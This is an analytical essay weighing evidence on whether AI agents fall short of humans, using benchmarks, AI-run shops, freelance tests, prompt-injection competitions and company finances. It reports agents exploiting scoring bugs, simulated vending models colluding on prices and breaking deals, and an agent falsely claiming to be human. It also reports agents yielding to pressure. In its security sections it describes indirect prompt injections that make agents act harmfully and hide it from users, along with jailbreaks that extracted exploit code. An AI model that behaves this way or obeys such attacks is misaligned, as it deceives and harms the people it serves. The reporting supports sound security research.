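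Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is even bigger. He takes estimates, based on METR's trend, of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set.

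Naam's ratios need some care, because he estimates the time horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and METR didn't measure them. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would need, the difference between insiders and contractors could also explain much of the gap. Even so, his comparison is good evidence against treating METR's headline figure as the length of a job one can hand to an agent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph often suggest AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects this reading and says even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

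As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. There are so few long tasks that a handful can change a model's result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could gain a lot if its model did well on some of them through luck or overfitting (training that fits the test too closely).

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about human task times affects METR's results. If METR's times were consistently too high or too low by about as much as one person's time differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. That would make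 the hardest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and could affect the trend as well as the individual figures.

METR answers complaints about the 50% success rate by pointing out that the trend at 80% is almost the same. In the original study, the doubling time was 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. This is a good defence of the trend but doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a model today. If both time horizons keep growing and the ratio between them stays constant, a model will still be unreliable at tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

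### People fail long tasks too

A 50% success rate is only slightly worse than what the people METR hired achieved on its longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded on the research problems and the tasks of a minute or more. On the tasks that take seconds, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%). Expecting an AI to complete long tasks every time therefore sets a standard that skilled professionals did not meet under the same conditions. Chen and his colleagues likewise argue that, when judging intelligence, we shouldn't hold machines to a standard we don't apply to individual people.

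The 51% figure probably understates how reliable people are at work. On the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark was the average human score, so many attempts were bound to miss it. The participants also had little context, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Because the figure combines one-minute tasks with 30-hour ones, it also doesn't show how often people succeed at tasks of any particular length. A fair comparison would fit the same curve to people as to models and find the task length at which each group's success rate falls to 50% or 80%.

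METR also bases a task's length only on the people who completed it successfully, ignoring those who gave up or got it wrong. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 15 and 18.

Two agents or people with the same success rate may differ in how useful they are. Since agents are fast, a user can run one several times and keep an answer that passes a check. But GPT-5's results suggest a limit to this. If it always fails a third of the tasks near its horizon, retrying can't raise its success rate there above about two-thirds. An agent's failures may also be harder to spot, and an agent that hands in a result it got by exploiting a bug does more damage than a contractor who admits to being stuck. METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours that its scoring had counted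 as successes, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, according to Metavert.

Mukobi was right about long tasks when he wrote in August 2024. GPT-4o, released that May by OpenAI, had a horizon of five or six minutes on METR's newer task set. At the end of 2026, his criticism is wrong for well-defined software tasks that take up to about a day. The best models succeed at these at least half the time, which is roughly how often METR's skilled participants succeeded at its longer tasks. The average adult can't program and couldn't do most of them. Employees who know their own company's code and specialists whose work depends on judgment still have an advantage.

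This is too little evidence for the label "below-human", which requires a comparison with people in general rather than with insiders or experts. Long tasks could still support the label if models failed at ones ordinary people manage, such as getting a bathroom decorated or keeping a small business going for months. METR's software tasks can't show whether models fail at such work, because they leave out most of what makes it difficult: other people, changing circumstances and the lack of a clear end point.

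## AI agents running shops and doing freelance jobs

Running a shop, unlike METR's software tasks, doesn't come with clear instructions or a definite end. For as long as the shop is in business, its manager has to notice problems, such as candles that aren't selling or a clerk who is always late, and decide what to do about them. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has had agents run vending machines and, later, a boutique and a café. Other researchers have given agents freelance projects that professionals had already done for pay.

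### The shop in San Francisco

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop that opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the business to make much money, according to SFist (2026).

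Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is cheaper and weaker than Anthropic's best models, though TechFeed's August summary of an article in The Decoder lists Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic has since released stronger models than either, so the shop tests agents from early and mid-2026.

The agent, Luna, made most of the choices a shop owner normally makes. It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, when one job candidate pointed out that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a cheerful post written in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, reported that revenue was growing,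 local artists had agreed to sell work on consignment, and the shop had a book club.

After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, which draws on reporting by the business magazine Inc. Luna had ordered misprinted mugs, $700 worth of prints of its own art, and 1,000 toilet seat covers, which it listed as merchandise. It also kept reordering things that didn't sell.

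These purchases probably explain little of the loss. Four months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $30,000, almost half the total, and the shop also had to pay wages and fitting-out costs. The larger problem seems to be that hardly anyone wanted what the shop sold. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September and found no other customers. The shop's revenue was far below even the cost of Luna's tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to set charges for their models.

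The published figures differ. The SFGate reporter wrote that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left in September, but a loss of $62,000 would leave $38,000. One of the reports may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, repeats the $62,000 figure and adds that the shop fell behind on its rent, which the other accounts don't mention.

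### What people still did

People did a good deal of the work in the businesses that Andon Labs calls autonomous. They signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Luna told Sherwood News that an employee of the lab approves some spending, and that the board must agree to large purchases and changes to opening hours. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* also reports that lab staff approve significant purchases. If so, somebody could have stopped the worst orders, and the losses are partly due to the lab wanting to see what would happen.

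The clerks do the physical work and some of the thinking. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Slashdot, clerk Felix Johnson said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. When Luna tells a clerk to check something in the back room, the clerk may ignore it to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked someone to pick it up. But the same article quotes a clerk who considers Luna a "decent manager" and likes how flexible it is about time off.

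Luna was too flexible about lateness for the shop's good. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Before hiring this person, Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further lateness. Luna then lost track of the handbook. It recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, even though the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late.

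The lab eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Luna's part in the decision may have been smaller still. According to the newsletter LobsterBlog, which cites a report in TIME, Luna at first recommended only a formal warning and changed its recommendation after a manager asked a leading question. Stan quotes Petersson as saying that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner".

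### A café with no stove

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona did well at getting the business started. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. A year earlier, few people would have trusted an agent with these tedious errands, which involve strangers and paperwork.

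The daily running of the café went worse. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches, and that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for customers to see.

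By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Setting up a café is expensive, so a loss in the first month meant little. Setup costs were a less convincing explanation for losses six months later. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

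### Project Vend

Both shops grew out of a smaller experiment, Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius ran a shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic told the agent that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People from Andon Labs restocked the machine for an hourly fee.

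Claudius found suppliers and took special orders, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. They also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. For a while, it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

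For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and changed the harness. Claudius got better tools for searching the web and for tracking customers, stock and costs. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking an item's price and delivery time before promising it to anyone. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Because the model and harness changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but Anthropic thought the procedures were among the most useful changes. A second agent that acted as chief executive helped much less, since it tended to be as generous as Claudius.

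Other machines from this period did no better than the original. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of them, none of which had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The report attributes this to weak long-term planning and a habit of putting customers' happiness before profit. One agent offered customers credit that amounted to a loan at a terrible interest rate for the lender. Futurism reports that another machine, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists had set out to manipulate it, so that case is better evidence about agents' resistance to attack than about their ability to run a shop.

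Progress since then has been quick. By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs thought that running vending machines was "too easy" for the best models, so it moved on to a real shop, according to a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The agents' failures at Andon Market therefore came in a harder job than the one they failed at in 2025. A vending machine has no staff to manage, no opening hours and a small range of goods, and people in an office will walk past it whatever it stocks.

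### A simulated year of vending

Testing agents in real shops is slow, and no two shops are alike, so Andon Labs also built a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's average final bank balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

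Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a version of the test in which three models ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models soon began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. An agent that can do this understands at least part of the business, although in most countries the people responsible for it would be breaking the law by fixing prices.

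Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, based on a profit of $206 a day for 302 days. Opus 5 made about 18% of that, but the comparison is too harsh because it had to compete with two rivals for the same customers. Epoch AI says a strong human strategy could reach $63,000 and concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but this goes too far because the figure was calculated by people who know how the simulation works. It shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much a person would earn if they had to discover the customers' habits and the suppliers' tricks while running the business.

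The original version of Vending-Bench did have a human result, which IntuitionLabs gives as $844, far below the thousands of dollars that models such as Grok 4 earned. But it is a weak baseline because it came from a single participant who spent an afternoon with an unfamiliar simulation. The two human figures differ by a factor of 75, so a model that ends the year with $11,000 is far above or far below human level depending on which figure is used.

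### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects cover 23 categories from the freelancing site Upwork and include architectural drawings, product designs, animated videos, video games, audio editing and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours, and the average was close to 29.

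Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work the freelancer delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files. Three human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as a finished job at least as good. This test is much stricter than automatic scoring.

The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so on five (2.1%). The agents did best at audio, simple images, written reports and data visualisation. On other kinds of project, they often handed in incomplete work, such as videos far shorter than the brief required, or files that were corrupt or in the wrong format. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. The most common complaint, which applied to nearly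 half of the failures, was that the work was not up to professional quality.

Those agents are now more than a year old, and several generations of models have replaced them, so the 2.5% figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do in December 2026. It is better evidence about 2025, when models were already winning olympiad medals but could complete only a few of these jobs.

The index is also easier than freelancing in that it leaves out work that depends on talking to the client, and each brief defines the task in advance. Unlike the index, the shops test whether an agent can work out for itself what needs doing.

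### Why the agents failed

The failures have several causes, and they don't all count against the model:

| Cause | Examples | Where the limit lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lost memory | The forgotten handbook; repeated orders at the café | Model and harness |
| Poor judgment | Eggs without a stove; stock nobody wanted | Mostly the model |
| Yielding to pressure | Tungsten cubes sold at a loss; days off that closed the shop | Mostly the model's training |
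| Weak handling of files and images | The electrical cover; corrupt files in freelance projects | Model and harness |
| Missing tools or legal standing | Leases, permits, employment contracts | Mostly neither |

Memory failures are the hardest to attribute to either the model or the harness. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the café's repeated orders on Mona's limited context window, which no longer held the earlier ones. A harness that showed current stock before every purchase would prevent much of this. Luna's case is different, because the harness had stored the handbook rule. Luna didn't consult it when the clerk came in late, but found it as soon as someone told it to look.

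A programmer could fix that too, by showing the model the attendance policy whenever someone is late. But the programmer would then have to foresee which rules will matter and when, which is a large part of a manager's job. A person who had written the policy would remember it when a clerk arrived an hour late. The failure is therefore partly due to the model, which can't form lasting memories of its own, however good its notes are.

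Procedures can make up for poor judgment when somebody already knows the right routine. They helped Claudius by replacing decisions it made badly with steps it could follow, such as checking a price before quoting it. Luna could not have learned from a checklist what people in Cow Hollow want to buy.

AI agents probably yield to pressure because developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable. Luna and Mona approved every request for time off, including seven at short notice that left a shop closed, according to LobsterBlog. LobsterBlog also reports that they forgave 27 late arrivals without a warning, although Stan reports that Luna did issue warnings. The staff were making ordinary requests, not attacking the agents. Spending limits and human approval reduce the damage, but an agent that can't refuse requests is still a bad manager.

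The legal obstacles are weak evidence about an AI's ability, because a brilliant human who had to work under them would need the same help. An AI can't sign a lease in its own name. Andon Labs employs the staff at both shops so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment, a precaution that would make sense even if Luna were an excellent manager. These limits still matter a great deal to whether AI can replace a shop manager.

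### Would untrained people do any better?

Most people have never run a shop, and many who try lose money. Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. If the shop keeps half the price of what it sells, it needs $500 of sales a day to cover rent, before paying any staff. An ordinary adult with the same lease and no experience could easily have lost $62,000 in four months. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Petersson has also said he doubts humans could do "much better" than AI at running the vending machine.

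This reply is even stronger for the Remote Labor Index, which compares agents with professionals working in their own trades and uses the freelancers' accepted work as the standard. No single freelancer could do all 240 projects. A typical adult given projects such as an architectural model, a video game and an animated advertisement would probably complete very few to a standard that clients would pay for, and might not beat 2.5%. The index is good evidence that the agents of 2025 couldn't replace freelancers, but it can't show that those agents were less capable than the average person.

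The reply is less convincing for the specific mistakes the agents made in the shops. The café's own baristas noticed that it couldn't cook eggs, and a shop clerk knew better than Luna when to stay on the sales floor. These workers weren't retail experts. They could see the room, while the agents relied on messages and photographs, but the agents didn't need to see the room to remember ordering 3,000 gloves or writing a rule about lateness. On these points, the agents did worse than ordinary employees, even if an ordinary employee would also have failed to make the shop profitable.

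That comparison is based on anecdotes, mostly from a company that chose which ones to publish. Andon Labs has not run a second shop with a human manager, and Petersson's remark that a human boss would have acted sooner is his opinion. A fair test would give several people without retail experience the same budget and rent, and have them manage the shop through cameras, email and a phone. It would also count their wages, since Luna's tokens already cost more than the shop earns.

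## How chatbots and agents hold up under attack

Luna and Mona gave in to staff who were only asking for a day off. Mukobi's second shortfall, poor robustness, concerns people who deliberately try to make a model fail, mainly through jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a cyberattack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads while working for someone else, and the agent follows them.

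A jailbroken model may do the forbidden task very well, so a jailbreak shows poor judgment more than a lack of skill. Prompt injection is more direct evidence of limited ability, because the agent fails at the job its user gave it, like an assistant who pays a forged invoice.

### Why models are open to attack

An LLM receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in it reliably marks which words have authority. Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan: "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries." They argue that every proposed fix gives attackers something new to imitate or exploit.

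Conventional software can keep commands apart from data. For example, a well-designed database treats whatever a customer types into the "name" box as a name, even if it looks like a command. Developers train models to put the developer's rules first and to distrust instructions from elsewhere, but this learned habit can fail when the wording is unfamiliar. A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want an agent to follow a manual or work through a to-do list.

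Attackers can also try many times, using what they learn from each attempt to improve the next. A bank clerk who has turned away the same stranger twice will be suspicious the third time, but a model that starts each conversation from scratch has no memory of earlier attempts.

### The 2025 competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the largest test of agents' defences up to that time with the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition as red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

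Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 LLMs from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They did not know which model they were facing. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, simulated tools and rules it must not break. In one, a shopping assistant had to refuse to buy a gun for a customer identified as 14. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

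The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or roughly once in every 29 tries. All the models failed repeatedly, and none was safe against any of the kinds of misbehaviour the organisers had chosen. Attacks worked far more often when they came through material the agent was reading than when the attacker talked to it directly:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
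|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Pursuit of a harmful objective | 7.0% | No figure | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

These rates are higher than one in 29, presumably because they count successes per session and a session could include several attempts. The high rate for indirect attacks is more worrying for anyone who wants to use an agent as an assistant, since reading other people's emails and documents is a large part of the job.

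The researchers then tried 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the targets with one attack per target, and most did so on close to 100% with ten. These attacks were already known to work, so the figures show what a well-prepared attacker could achieve, and an amateur starting from nothing would do much worse.

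### Did stronger models do better?

More capable AI models are only slightly harder to attack, if at all. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and better on capability benchmarks, but not proportionally harder to attack. Two small OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar abilities but differed greatly in robustness. More time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

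A second competition had similar results with newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. This time all the attacks were indirect. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. For example, an email assistant might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary.

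Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against models that scored higher on a benchmark of hard science questions (correlation −0.31). This was not statistically significant, though with only 13 models the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Within Anthropic's Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the larger models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, and attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on Kimi.

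Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the developer and its training methods than on capability. If so, robustness is a poor guide to whether a model's average ability is above or below the human average, because a developer could improve robustness or average ability without much improving the other.

### How a small success rate grows

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but attackers don't have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

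1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5% per attempt, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting through within 10 attempts, 39% within 100 and 99% within 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula overstates how quickly the danger grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measurements from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, which can be compared with the formula:

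| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but much too high at 100, probably because the model is easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others, where further attempts achieve little. In the second competition, for example, Opus 4.5 never failed in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Even so, a model that resists 95% of single attacks but fails 63% of the time against an attacker who keeps trying isn't safe to leave unsupervised with anything valuable.

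The rates in the second competition may also overstate the danger in ordinary use. Attackers could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get only one message to the agent.

### Defences in 2026

Where an agent works can matter as much as which model it uses. VentureBeat reports that, in figures Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, none of 200 attacks worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

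Later models did much better. According to The Decoder, indirect attacks in Gray Swan's test had a 5.5% success rate after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The more capable Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, at 2.8%, which again suggests that capability doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

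If the 15 attempts were independent, a 2.0% chance that at least one succeeds would imply a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt and a 13% chance of at least one success in 100. The real chance after 100 attempts is probably lower, for the same reason that the formula was too pessimistic about Opus 4.5. The 63% figure comes from a different set of attacks, so comparing it with these results can't establish exactly how much safer the newer model is. A fixed test is also easier to withstand than a determined person, who can invent an attack that the test doesn't contain. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

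In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external test of indirect attacks. But Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, so resisting hidden instructions and doubting a user's claims are evidently separate skills.

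Defences against jailbreaks have improved less steadily. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months later, the institute announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and the hours experts need are a much weaker barrier if a program can do the work.

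In June 2026, a single jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of the world's best models. Researchers at Amazon had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code for exploiting one. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The government lifted the controls 19 days later.

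Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for harmful requests and blocks them. Anthropic said that the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time and that anything it missed would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because searching for a security flaw looks much the same whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

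Outsiders can't easily tell how serious a reported jailbreak is. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher shared supposedly dangerous outputs from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an interest in that answer, but the distinction is reasonable, because getting a model to break a rule is easier than getting it to say something that does real harm.

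### The hijacked tool at Binance

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says the theft involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an AI tool that the company used internally (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

People disagree about how much the AI mattered. Before Binance published its account, Eric Schiffer told Fox Business that the theft signalled a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blamed staff who had AI write their software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert stressed that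 the company's own AI tools had become part of the attack.

The concern about Binance's own tools fits the company's account better than Schiffer's warning does, because the AI tool belonged to the victim and Schiffer was warning about attackers who use AI. It is much less clear whether the theft would have failed without the tool, since the thieves had already got a tampered program into the company and might have found another route. The fake interview also fooled a person, so the case illustrates human gullibility at least as well as it illustrates weak AI.

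### Does being easy to fool make a system below human?

The best evidence that skill doesn't guarantee resistance to attack comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well itself. Human experts could learn the trick and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The weakness remained even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

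KataGo would no longer qualify as superhuman on a strict reading of Google DeepMind's top level, which requires a system to outperform all humans. But nobody would call it a below-human Go player, because it would beat almost everyone who didn't know the trick. Mukobi's label concerns average performance, which can be superhuman even if attackers can find cases where the system performs terribly.

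People can be deceived too. Fraud is a large industry, and many employers send staff fake phishing emails because they know some will click. But neither competition tested human assistants against the same attacks, so the success rates against agents can't be compared directly with how often people fall for fraud. A fair test would give office workers the same inboxes, tools and rules, and pay strangers to mislead them.

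Ordinary adults would probably do much better than the agents of 2025 on some of the scenarios. Few shop assistants would be likely to sell a gun to a customer they knew was 14, whatever the customer typed. People are also fairly good at noticing that a note inside a document didn't come from their boss. They might do worse against a fraudster who spent weeks winning their trust, or when they were too tired to read carefully. The competitions mostly tested deception that people are good at resisting, so even a large human advantage there wouldn't mean that people are harder to fool in general.

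A fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, but an attack that works on one copy of a model can be reused on the others because they all have the same weaknesses. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked again at least half the time. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also succeeded against other companies' models, at rates of 44% to 81%. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine different models. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, the same attack may therefore work on all of them at once.

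Current models can't form lasting memories, so an attack that works once may work again an hour later, whereas a person who has lost money to a scam will usually recognise it next time.

But developers can fix a known weakness everywhere at once. Anthropic put the new classifier in front of every Fable 5 user on the day the model returned, while an employer warning 10,000 people about a new scam has to rely on them to read the email and remember it. A new attack is more dangerous for models than for people because every copy of a model shares the same weakness, but once the developer has fixed that weakness for all users, the attack is less dangerous for models than for people.

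These are good reasons to limit what an agent can do with a bank account or a customer database, however clever it is, but they give little support to the label "below-human". The agents of 2025 were probably worse than most adults at working out whose instructions to follow, but that is one ability among many. The best models of 2026 are much better at it, and without a human baseline it is no longer safe to assume that they are worse at it than people.

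## Whether AI has paid for itself

Andon Market earned less than its AI manager's tokens cost. This is a small example of Mukobi's third shortfall, a poor return on investment, though Mukobi didn't specify whose return. An AI company can lose money on a product that its customers profit from, and a tool can speed up all of a customer's workers without changing the customer's profit. So it helps to ask separately whether AI companies make a profit, whether the firms that buy AI gain from it, whether workers get more done, and whether a country produces more per hour worked.

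### The companies that make AI

Many investors shared Mukobi's doubts in 2024. That June, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia estimated that the industry needed about $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending on data centres. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to The New York Times. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $1 billion at the start of 2025.

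Both companies now sell far more. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, compares their results for the third quarter of 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

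The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. The adjusted figures leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares.

With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, about three cents for every dollar of sales. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than under its multi-year deals. The quarter's costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

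Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but this is a poor measure of how the business performed. Most of the loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can turn into shares. As a company becomes more valuable, so do its notes, and accountants record the increase as a loss.

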